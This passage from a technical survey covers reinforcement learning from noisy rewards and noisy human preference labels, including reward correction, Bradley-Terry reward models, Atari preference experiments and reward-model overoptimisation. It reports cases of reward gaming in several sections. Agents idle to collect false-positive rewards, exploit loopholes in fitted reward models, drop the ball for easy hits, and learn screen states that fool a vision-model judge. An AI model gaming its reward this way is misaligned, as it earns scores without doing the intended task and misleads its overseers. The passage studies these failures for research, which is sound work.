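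They also trained PPO on seven Atari games and reported average scores for five of them. With known error rates, the correction raised the average score by 70% at a noise level of 0.1, 120% at 0.3 and 757% at 0.7. With estimated rates, the gains were 85%, 81% and 649%. These figures compare totals over the five games, so the games with the highest scores affect them most. Results for individual games were less consistent. In Phoenix at 0.7, the score rose from 127 to 4,970 with known rates and to 2,792 with estimated ones. In Seaquest at 0.3, it fell from 409 to 262 with estimated rates.

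The gains at 0.7 are large partly because the uncorrected rewards were so misleading. When both error rates are 0.7, J is −0.4 and failure earns more reward than success.

In some runs, agents did better with corrected rewards than with true ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra noise made the agents explore more. The difference could also be due to chance, since the team usually trained only three policies per setting.

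### Estimating the error rates

Designers rarely know the error rates in advance. Wang and colleagues estimate them during training by majority vote. For each action in each state, the agent records the observed rewards and takes the most common one as the true reward. It counts any observed reward that differs from this one as an error, and pools the counts over all states and actions to estimate the confusion matrix.

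Suppose a robot has tried to open an unlocked drawer 50 times and a locked door 50 times. The sensor reported success 36 times for the drawer and 4 times for the door. The majority vote gives the drawer a true reward of 1 and the door a true reward of 0. The estimated FNR is 14/50 = 0.28, the estimated FPR is 4/50 = 0.08, and J is 0.64.

The agent starts with no correction and updates the matrix as readings accumulate. In a small test environment, Wang and colleagues changed the error rates three times during training, and the estimates tracked the changes because the agent kept only recent readings.

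In long episodes, slightly underestimating the FPR can cancel the benefit of the correction. In the idling example, the true FPR is 0.1. If the agent estimates 0.08, each idle step still earns 0.02/0.92 ≈ 0.022 on average after correction. Over 50 steps that comes to 1.09, exactly as much as finishing the task earns.

A majority vote also works only if the most common reading is the correct one. In CartPole with 70% noise, the most common reading is −1 in every state, so a plain majority vote would give −1 as the true reward. Wang and colleagues still report accurate estimates at noise levels up to 0.9, but don't explain how the vote avoided this problem.

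The method fails if the true rewards are themselves random, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every step of a game has a 30% chance of earning a real reward of 1, and the sensor is perfect. The most common reading is 0, so the agent treats the real rewards as false positives and estimates a false positive rate of 0.3. After correction, the rewards at every step average 0 instead of the true average of 0.3. From the readings alone, the agent can't distinguish this game from one where the true reward is always 0 and the sensor is wrong 30% of the time.

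Errors that depend on the state cause a different problem. Suppose a sensor wrongly reports success for 20% of failures in one room and none in another, with no false negatives. Pooling the two rooms gives an estimated false positive rate of 10%. After correction, failing earns an average of 0.11 in the first room and −0.11 in the second, so an agent that can choose will go to the first room and idle there.

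Wang and colleagues propose a separate confusion matrix for each state. If the designer knows all of these matrices, the proof of convergence still holds, and the number of samples needed depends on the state whose matrix has the smallest determinant. Estimating the matrices by majority vote can fail, however. When the cleaning robot's camera faces the wall, practically every reading is too high, so the majority reading is false and the method finds no errors to correct. Detecting the fault requires information from outside that state, as with decoupled feedback.

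### Sharing readings between similar states

Voting separately on each state's reward also requires many visits to each state. Wang and colleagues had to divide Pendulum into 16,000 states to collect repeated readings. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, replaced the vote with a neural network. The network takes the state, the action and the next state as input and predicts how likely each reward level is to be observed, so readings from one state improve the predictions for similar ones.

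The method then moves each reward to the level that the network predicts is most likely. If a reading falls in the fourth interval and the network predicts the seventh, the method adds three interval widths to the reward. Training gives extra weight to readings far from the network's prediction, so that the method doesn't treat a rare high reward as an error when the agent first finds one.

The network also needs a set number of intervals. Too few merge levels that the noise affects differently, and too many require more data. A second version trains several networks with different numbers of intervals. As the number grows, the prediction error first rises and then levels off, roughly where the intervals match those of the noise. The method uses that point to choose a network.

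Chen and colleagues report that their methods had the best return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. In these settings, errors depended only on the true reward, as the new methods assume. The correction still relies on the most likely reading being right, so, like the majority vote, it would fail where a state's readings are consistently wrong.

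### Task structures and noisy event detectors

In many tasks the reward depends on what happened earlier. A robot that delivers coffee to an office should be rewarded on arrival only if it has already visited the coffee machine. A reward machine is a diagram of such a task, with one state for each stage and rules for which events lead from one stage to the next. If the robot's coffee detector makes mistakes, the robot can lose track of the stage it is in.

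*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents Prob-IRM, a method that learns the diagram from noisy detections. Each detector has known false-positive and false-negative rates, as in the binary noise model. Prob-IRM uses these rates and how common each event is to calculate the probability that a detected event really happened.

That probability can be low even for a good detector. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid with 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. The detector is right 99% of the time in both directions, so J is 0.98. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, a detection means that it has found coffee with probability

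(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

About a third of all detections are false, because the detector checks 53 empty cells for every one that contains a coffee machine. The robot therefore keeps a probability for each stage of the task and feeds these probabilities into its policy.

To learn the diagram, Prob-IRM draws several possible versions of each recorded episode, including or leaving out each event according to its probability. A logic program then searches for a simple diagram that fits most of these versions, and it can ignore unlikely ones at a small penalty. The method learns a new diagram when the current one predicts episode outcomes badly. It assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success or failure, for example because a person checks, so it has one reliable signal for testing the noisy ones.

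In the 2024 tests, agents with learned diagrams often matched agents with correct handmade ones, but did worse on the hardest task at the two highest noise levels. When all the detectors for the coffee task were noisy, the method became very slow if fewer than about 75% of detections were correct.

The 2026 version replaced the table of action values with PPO and added a game with continuous movement, in which the agent must touch coloured balls in the right order. In the main tests, only the detectors for the first required event were noisy. With 80% confidence in those detectors, Prob-IRM solved five of the six tasks and did worse on the sixth, a tour of four locations. An earlier method that treats every detection as correct did well on most tasks with perfect detectors, but much worse with noisy ones.

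At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three locations in order, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. When each detection is right 80% of the time, three detections are all right 51% of the time and five only 33%, so error-free examples of a long task are rare.

False detections also built up over an episode. Each step carried a small chance that the robot would wrongly move to a later stage, so in long episodes it could register the task as finished when it wasn't. In one test with noise in all the detectors, the learned diagram did better than the handmade one because it happened to slow this build-up.

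The calculation also treats every detection as new evidence. If the robot stays next to a possible coffee machine and gets the same reading three times, its confidence rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, although the repeated readings add no new information. Advise has the same weakness when a trainer repeats a mistake. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments. In another test, they used trained classifiers as detectors. The classifiers' accuracy varied from event to event, and even agents with the correct diagram failed to reach full performance.

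### A vision model as a noisy judge

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* applies the two-level correction to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Most desktop programs don't report whether a task is complete, so a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judges this from the instruction and the final screenshot, answering yes or no.

The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for programs on macOS, Windows and Linux. They set aside a third to measure the judge's errors against correct labels, separately for each operating system. They trained the agent, UI-TARS, with PPO on the remaining tasks and on tasks from three existing datasets, using either the judge's raw answers or the corrected ones as rewards. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed on three benchmarks, one for each operating system.

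| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model for all systems, raw rewards | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model for all systems, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One model per system, raw rewards | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One model per system, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Training on the judge's answers improved performance in every case, even without a correction. According to the paper's conclusion, uncorrected rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but its figures show an improvement of at least 10 percentage points. The correction added 5.1 points on average when each system had its own model, but only 1.6 when all three shared one.

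It isn't clear why the correction helped. The agent gets one reward at the end of each attempt, so false positives can't add up over the steps as they do in the idling example. Within each operating system, the correction subtracts one fixed number from every reward and divides the result by another. Apart from a small effect of discounting, this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The paper notes that such a change shouldn't matter on average to this type of algorithm, although it can affect how stable training is. The gains may come from the different scale of the rewards, or partly from chance, since the success rates have no error bars.

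The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same during training. The paper warns that they may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens. Suppose the researchers measured an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3. The agent then learns to leave the screen in a state that the judge mistakes for success in 40% of failed attempts. The correction still subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.6, so a failed attempt receives (0.4 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.5 on average, half as much as a success. The paper suggests measuring the rates separately for each type of task. The researchers would also have to keep labelling the agent's new attempts during training to catch this kind of change.

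## Reward models fitted to noisy comparisons, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to between a few hundred and a few thousand comparisons of video clips to save raters' time. Their system used the model's predictions as an ordinary reward, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adds up over time, whereas TAMER chose the action with the highest prediction.

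The raters compared clips instead of scoring them because they found comparisons much easier to make consistently. For simulated robots, training the reward model on comparisons also worked much better than training it on each clip's exact total reward, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

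### The Bradley-Terry model

A rater could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they were impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. To turn these answers into rewards, they used a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards of the two clips, each added up over the whole clip. The probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is

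P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The predicted probability that a person prefers the first option depends only on the gap R₁ − R₂. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 3 gives 95% and 6 gives 99.8%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total, over all labels, of the loss

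−[μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

where μ is 1 if the rater preferred clip 1, 0 if the rater preferred clip 2 and ½ for a tie. If the model predicts a gap of 1, a label that agrees with it adds 0.31 to the loss and a label that disagrees adds 1.31. The best fit makes the predicted probability match the observed share of labels, so if 73 of 100 labels favour clip 1, the fitted gap is about 1.

Adding the same amount to the reward at every step doesn't change these probabilities if the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards to an average of zero and scaled them to a constant standard deviation. In episodes of varying length, an arbitrary constant could still change the best policy, as it does when a sensor adds 0.2 at every step. The researchers had removed such episodes, but they did so because when an episode ends can reveal what the task is.

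The Bradley-Terry model allows only for noise that depends on the difference in reward between two clips. It assumes that raters disagree often when the difference is small and almost never when it is large. Frequent disagreement therefore counts as evidence of a small difference, and the fit can't distinguish disagreement caused by similar rewards from disagreement caused by careless answers.

### What flipped labels do to the fitted reward

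Suppose that raters reverse each label with probability ε, whatever the clips show. If a rater without this fault would prefer clip 1 with probability P, the observed share of labels for clip 1 is

(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

This is the formula for a noisy yes-or-no reward, with both error rates equal to ε and J = 1 − 2ε. A reward model that ignores the flips fits its reward gap to the observed share. For example, with ε = 0.25 and a true gap of 3, P is 0.953 and the observed share is 0.726, so the fitted gap is log(0.726/0.274) ≈ 0.98.

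| True gap | Fitted gap, ε = 0.05 | Fitted gap, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 1.09 |
| Upper limit | 2.94 | 1.10 |

Small reward gaps shrink by roughly the factor J, as noisy rewards do. Large gaps are capped at log((1 − ε)/ε), because even the best clip loses a share ε of its comparisons. More labels don't correct either effect, since they only bring the fit closer to the values in the table.

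Gaps fitted to separate pairs also stop adding up. If three clips have true rewards of 6, 3 and 0, and ε = 0.25, each gap of 3 is fitted as 0.98. These sum to 1.95 between the top and bottom clips, but direct comparisons of those two clips give a gap of 1.09, so no set of three rewards can match all the labels. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit has a gap of about 0.71 between neighbours. If they never compare the top clip with the bottom one, that gap is 0.98. The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs the researchers showed the raters.

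For any single pair, the fitted order is correct as long as ε is below one half, but the order of clips that nobody compared directly can still be wrong. Suppose raters compare a clip worth 6 only with a clip worth 3, and its fitted reward is 0.98 higher. A clip worth 5.5 is linked to the same clip worth 3 by a chain of five comparisons. Each true gap in the chain is 0.5 but is fitted as about 0.25, so the clip worth 5.5 ends up 1.23 above the clip worth 3, and therefore above the better clip worth 6. A neural network is less prone to this error than a table of separate scores, because it shares information between similar clips.

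The squeezed scale can change what the agent does even if it keeps the rewards in the right order. Suppose the agent can either take a certain reward of 3 or gamble on a 60% chance of 6 and a 40% chance of 0. The gamble has an expected reward of 3.6, so it is better. If raters have compared each outcome only with the one worth 0, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for the 3 and 1.09 for the 6. The gamble then appears to be worth 0.66, and the agent takes the certain reward. Rescaling the rewards doesn't fix this, because it multiplies the value of both options by the same number.

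### The 10% assumption and the ensemble

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that a rater responds at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers agree with the rater's real preference by luck, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. In the loss, the adjusted probability

0.9P + 0.05

takes the place of P. Their reason was that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, which doesn't fall to zero even when one clip is far better than the other.

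If the true flip rate is 5%, this adjustment removes the squeeze, because the model's predictions now allow for the better clip losing some comparisons. Wang and colleagues used the same arithmetic for rewards in 2018, but they subtracted the errors from the data, whereas this adjustment adds them to the prediction. From 2023, losses that correct for flips in language-model training used the same idea. If the assumed rate is too low, part of the squeeze remains. With a true flip rate of 25% and an assumed rate of 5%, a gap of 3 is estimated as 1.11 and a gap of 6 as 1.24.

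The adjustment also limits the damage from a single wrong label. Suppose the reward model predicts a gap of 6 in favour of one clip, and a rater picks the other by mistake. Under the plain loss, this label pulls the gap down with a strength (the slope of the loss) of almost 1, the maximum for any label. The strength is only about 0.04 under the adjusted loss, which treats such an unlikely label as a probable mistake. The drawback is that the adjusted loss gives equally little weight to a correct label when the reward model's prediction is badly wrong.

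The system also trained several reward models, usually three, and averaged their normalised predictions. Each model learned from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so it saw only about 63% of them. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the labels share. To choose new questions for the raters, the researchers looked for pairs on which the models disagreed. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

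### Human and synthetic labels compared

To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues ran the same system with synthetic labels, which always favour the clip with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones, depending on the task. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as or slightly worse than 5,500 synthetic labels, and often about as well as 3,300.

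If random flips alone explained that 40%, the 1/J² rule for noise would put J at about 0.77 and the flip rate at about 11%. This flip rate is only a rough upper estimate, because the researchers suggest two other causes. Contractors labelling the same run may have had different standards, and their uneven labelling rates could have concentrated the labels in a few kinds of situation. Each result with human labels also comes from a single run.

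Human labels worked better than synthetic labels in one task and better than the true reward in another. The researchers asked raters to prefer clips in which the four-legged Ant robot was standing upright, which helped it learn faster than it did from synthetic labels. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it struggles to learn from the game's score, which is the true reward. Raters favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the score. Some of those labels presumably disagreed with the score, but in a way that helped the agent learn.

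The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips didn't cover. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so volleys went on indefinitely. These labels were synthetic, so the reward model was at fault, not a rater.

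### Nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) separated these causes more carefully. The researchers trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels, about nine hours of work at their rate of 750 labels an hour. The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The researchers kept the 10% assumption but dropped the ensemble, because choosing questions by disagreement had worked no better than choosing them at random and had slowed training.

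In most games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones. The exceptions were these:

| Game | Human labels compared with synthetic | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | Better | The rater probably rewarded useful intermediate steps |
| Breakout | Clearly worse | The rater valued hitting the ball above scoring points |
| Pong | Clearly worse | The same |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | The rater punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the game is sensitive to wrong labels |

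In Breakout and Pong, the fitted reward sometimes made dropping the ball worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore dangerous rooms, punishing deaths made the agent passive. Ibarz and colleagues also found that their rater preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This created what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour instead of exploring.

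The rater consistently applied a standard that differed from the game score, and the reward model learned it. To measure how much mistakes contributed, the researchers deliberately mislabelled synthetic comparisons at different rates. They had observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their human raters, though they don't explain how they identified a mistake. At those rates, wrong labels had only a minor effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the failure in that game, while the difference in standards is the more likely cause in Breakout and Pong.

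The synthetic labels had their own weakness. A labeller that never errs picks 11 points over 10 just as consistently as it picks 100 over 10, so a single comparison does not show the size of the difference. The reward model can learn that size only from other comparisons that link the two scores. In Seaquest, a submarine can shoot enemies or collect divers and bring them to the surface. The labels did not show how much more the divers were worth, and the agent never learned to surface.

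### Reward models that stop learning

In the main experiments, raters kept labelling new clips while the agent trained. Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original procedure in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the reward model's score climbed while the game score collapsed, a clear case of overoptimisation.

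These reward models had learned from synthetic labels, so the loopholes didn't come from human mistakes. The paper traces some of them to rewards that arrived at slightly the wrong moment, which an agent could exploit. The fitted reward generally tracked the true reward well over 1,000 steps but was coarser over 25. A reward model can therefore look accurate when checked on overall scores and still contain errors that a policy will exploit.

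The exploitation didn't last when raters kept giving feedback. Once the agent used a loophole often, clips of it reached the raters, who marked them down, and the next version of the reward model stopped rewarding it. Game scores sometimes fell for a while as the reward model's scores rose, especially when labels were noisy. Continued feedback helps only if the rater recognises the behaviour as bad. It would not have stopped the Pong agent from dropping the ball if the rater kept preferring clips that showed a hit.

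### Simulated teachers with different faults

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses simulated teachers, each with one fault. Human labels are too slow and costly for testing many algorithms, and perfect synthetic labels are unrealistic.

| Teacher | How it labels |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Chooses with the probabilities of the Bradley-Terry model |
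| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its labels |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns much reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the clips are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

The Myopic teacher simulates a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2017 method and the newer PEBBLE algorithm on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE explores before the first question and rescores its past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the two that give wrong answers.

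The harm from Stoc is the more surprising of the two, because its labels follow exactly the distribution assumed in the reward model. Its errors shouldn't bias the fit, so the harm presumably comes from how little information each label carries when there are few labels. Mistake also reduces the information in each label, and it compresses the scale of the fitted rewards.

On the four-legged walking task, Skip and Equal were more useful than the Oracle. This is probably because the Oracle must pick a winner even when two clips barely differ, which trains the reward model to fit a clear preference between them. A tie indicates that the gap is small. Letting raters answer "about equal" or pass is therefore an easy improvement to a labelling interface.

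Lee and colleagues also tried to make training more robust to the Mistake teacher and found only marginal gains. They changed the labels from 1 to 0.95 and from 0 to 0.05. They describe this as following the earlier papers, but Christiano and colleagues changed the prediction, from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Smoothing the labels lowers the fitted gap further. For a true gap of 3 and a flip rate of 10%, the plain loss gives 1.83, the 2017 adjustment gives 2.22 and label smoothing gives 1.56. The marginal gains are therefore little evidence about how well the 2017 method works.

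### Ratings and comparisons of translations

Language researchers had reason to worry about noisy feedback before chat models existed. One team had tried to improve a translation system for online shopping using 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale, but the results were disappointing, and the team blamed unreliable ratings. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested whether comparisons would be more reliable.

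Two German-to-English systems translated the same 400 sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in pairs. Some items came up twice, which showed how consistently each student answered. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Agreement (alpha) | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
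|---|---|---|
| Between all raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between all raters, after adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| Of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Of those raters with themselves | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Comparisons had no clear advantage over ratings. Individual students seemed more consistent when comparing translations than when rating them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings improved once the researchers corrected for students who were generally strict or lenient, a correction that comparisons don't allow. Students found comparisons hardest when the two translations were similar or similarly bad.

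The last two rows of the table separate carelessness from differences in judgement. The five most consistent students in the comparison task agreed well with themselves but much less with one another, so most of their disagreement was probably about what makes a translation better. The eight most consistent students in the rating task agreed with one another almost as well as with themselves. The groups are small, and the two columns use slightly different versions of alpha, so the contrast is only suggestive.

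Kreutzer and colleagues then fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the comparisons, which they modeled with Bradley-Terry. The reward model fitted to ratings predicted translation quality better, and it needed feedback on only 800 translations. Training the translation system against it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by more than one point.

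These findings are consistent with the 2017 preference for comparisons. Raters have to invent a scale to score a robot's movement, while most students already have an idea of what makes a translation good or bad. A translation is also quick to reread, and one person can rate enough of them to reveal a personal bias.

### Agreement between raters of summaries

Language-model training nevertheless adopted comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objected that researchers had promoted comparisons for summarisation without evaluating their reliability. This objection is overstated, because Stiennon and colleagues reported agreement rates, including the 73% among the researchers themselves.

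It is tempting to convert such a figure into a flip rate. If two people share the same true preference and each reverses it independently with probability ε, they agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε²

Agreement of 73% then corresponds to a flip rate of about 16%, but two other explanations fit the same figure. The researchers might never flip a label but compare summaries whose rewards differ by about 1.65, in which case each of them picks the better one 84% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. Or they might agree completely on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54% because they value different things, such as brevity or coverage.

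Flipped labels call for a correction like the 10% assumption, but near-ties need none because the Bradley-Terry model already covers them. If people want different things, no correction can recover a single true preference, and someone has to decide whose preferences the reward model should follow. Asking the same person twice, as Kreutzer and colleagues did, helps to tell these cases apart, while measuring agreement between people doesn't.

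### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Recent estimates of label noise in public preference datasets range from 1% to 60%, mostly because researchers measure it differently. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, software that flags examples whose labels contradict a trained classifier's predictions, on five language datasets. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared human labels for two robot-hand datasets with the reward written by the benchmark's designers.

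| Dataset | Labels from | Estimated noise | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% | Cleanlab |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% | Cleanlab |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% | Cleanlab |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% | Cleanlab |
| SHP | People | 47.8% | Cleanlab |
| Pen-cloned | People | 55% | Benchmark reward |
| Pen-human | People | 60% | Benchmark reward |

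Pan and colleagues describe the flagged examples only as potentially noisy, and nobody checked them against what the raters preferred. If the figures were flip rates, two independent raters would agree just 52% of the time on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of conversations from Anthropic. For SHP, J would be 0.045, and a reward model would need about 500 times as many labels as with clean data.

The method may explain much of the difference between datasets. Pan and colleagues use reward models that evaluate one response at a time. That suits HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which include a score for each response. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. If each comparison is split into a "good" example and a "bad" one, a fine answer that lost to a slightly better one is labeled "bad". A classifier given only that answer will predict a different label, although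 the rater made no mistake. Cleanlab can also miss real errors, because a classifier that has learned a bias shared by most raters will predict the same biased labels.

Yang and colleagues call the labels behind the two robot-hand figures "exceptionally noisy" and regard them as the main limit on their method's performance there. But carelessness alone can't push the rate of disagreement with the benchmark above about 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. At 60%, J is −0.2, so the labels tend to favour the clip that the benchmark scores lower. Unless someone recorded the labels the wrong way round, the raters were probably judging by a different criterion from the benchmark's. They may have looked at how a clip ended, like the Myopic teacher, while the benchmark adds up reward over the whole clip.

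The training results are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. When Yang and colleagues flipped labels at random on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, every preference-based method they tested got worse as the flip rate approached 50%. If the human labels had simply been wrong 55% to 60% of the time, training on them should have produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Yet with those labels, Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, and an earlier method, DPPO, scored 76.3 and 75.1. But their method also imitated the recorded behaviour on these tasks, which could produce a good score even with useless labels. A third method, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.4, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its need for clips that appear in several comparisons.

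## How rater errors reach the trained model, from 2022

A reward model learns from wrong preference labels, and the language model trained against it then learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers began measuring both steps in 2022.

### From wrong labels to fixed errors

A noisy sensor makes a new error at each reading, so an agent can average the errors out by repeating an action. A reward model learns from a fixed set of labels. Once trained, it gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring the answer again doesn't show whether the score is right.

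Suppose raters reverse 25% of their labels at random, and answers can contain any of 1,000 bad features, such as a particular kind of invented source. An answer with a bad feature is always worse than the answer it is compared with. If each feature appears in only five labelled pairs, the chance that the worse answer wins at least three of them is

10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.10

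About 100 of the 1,000 bad features will therefore look good in the data. If each feature appeared in 50 pairs, a bad feature would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of winning most of them. A neural network may do better than this count suggests, because it shares information between similar features, but its scores for features that few labels cover are still guesses.

Training then selects among the reward model's mistakes, steering the policy away from the 900 bad features that get low scores and towards the 100 that get high ones. The raters' errors were random, but the reward model's errors depend on features of the text, so the policy can exploit them to raise its score. Q-learning overestimates values through a similar selection effect, because it takes the maximum of its estimates. New rewards gradually correct those estimates, whereas a reward model's mistakes remain until someone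 labels the policy's new answers.

### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against those models.

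They measured how far a policy had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain as the policy moves away from its starting point. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

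For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is highest at d = 2, where it equals 2(1 − 0.5) = 1. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so picking the best of 147 answers gives a divergence of 4 and a d of 2. Picking the best of 22,000 gives a d of 3 and a gain of only 0.75, although the chosen answers score higher on the reward model.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score, but going through the same labels four times didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

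The gold model labelled every pair correctly, so overoptimisation can happen without wrong labels. A reward model that is too small or trained on too few examples makes fixed errors even when its labels are correct. Gao and colleagues describe the experiment's main limitation as leaving out any difference between what raters prefer and what they would want on reflection.

### Why the true reward falls

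Simple noise in the scores would explain a disappointing gain, but not a decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The average true reward of answers with score s is then

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true reward and the error in the score have equal variance, answers with higher scores are still better on average, but the true reward rises by only half as much as the score. With both variances at 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.55 and an average true reward of 1.77.

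Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the labelled pairs, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher. The policy then keeps making its answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

New labels can correct such errors, as they did in Atari games when raters saw the agent using a loophole. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that splitting a total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 1.39βd. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

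### How far more labels can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the highest achievable true reward depends on the number of labels. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can raise the average true reward by more than

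σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm comes from the limit on how much selection can improve an answer. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels give no information about the rest. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Moving the policy by a KL divergence of K has a similar limit because it is roughly like choosing the best of eᴷ answers.

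More labels therefore justify moving the policy only slightly further. Ten times as many comparisons raise log(pM) by 2.3, so they allow only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Beyond that point, the labels don't provide the information needed to choose better answers.

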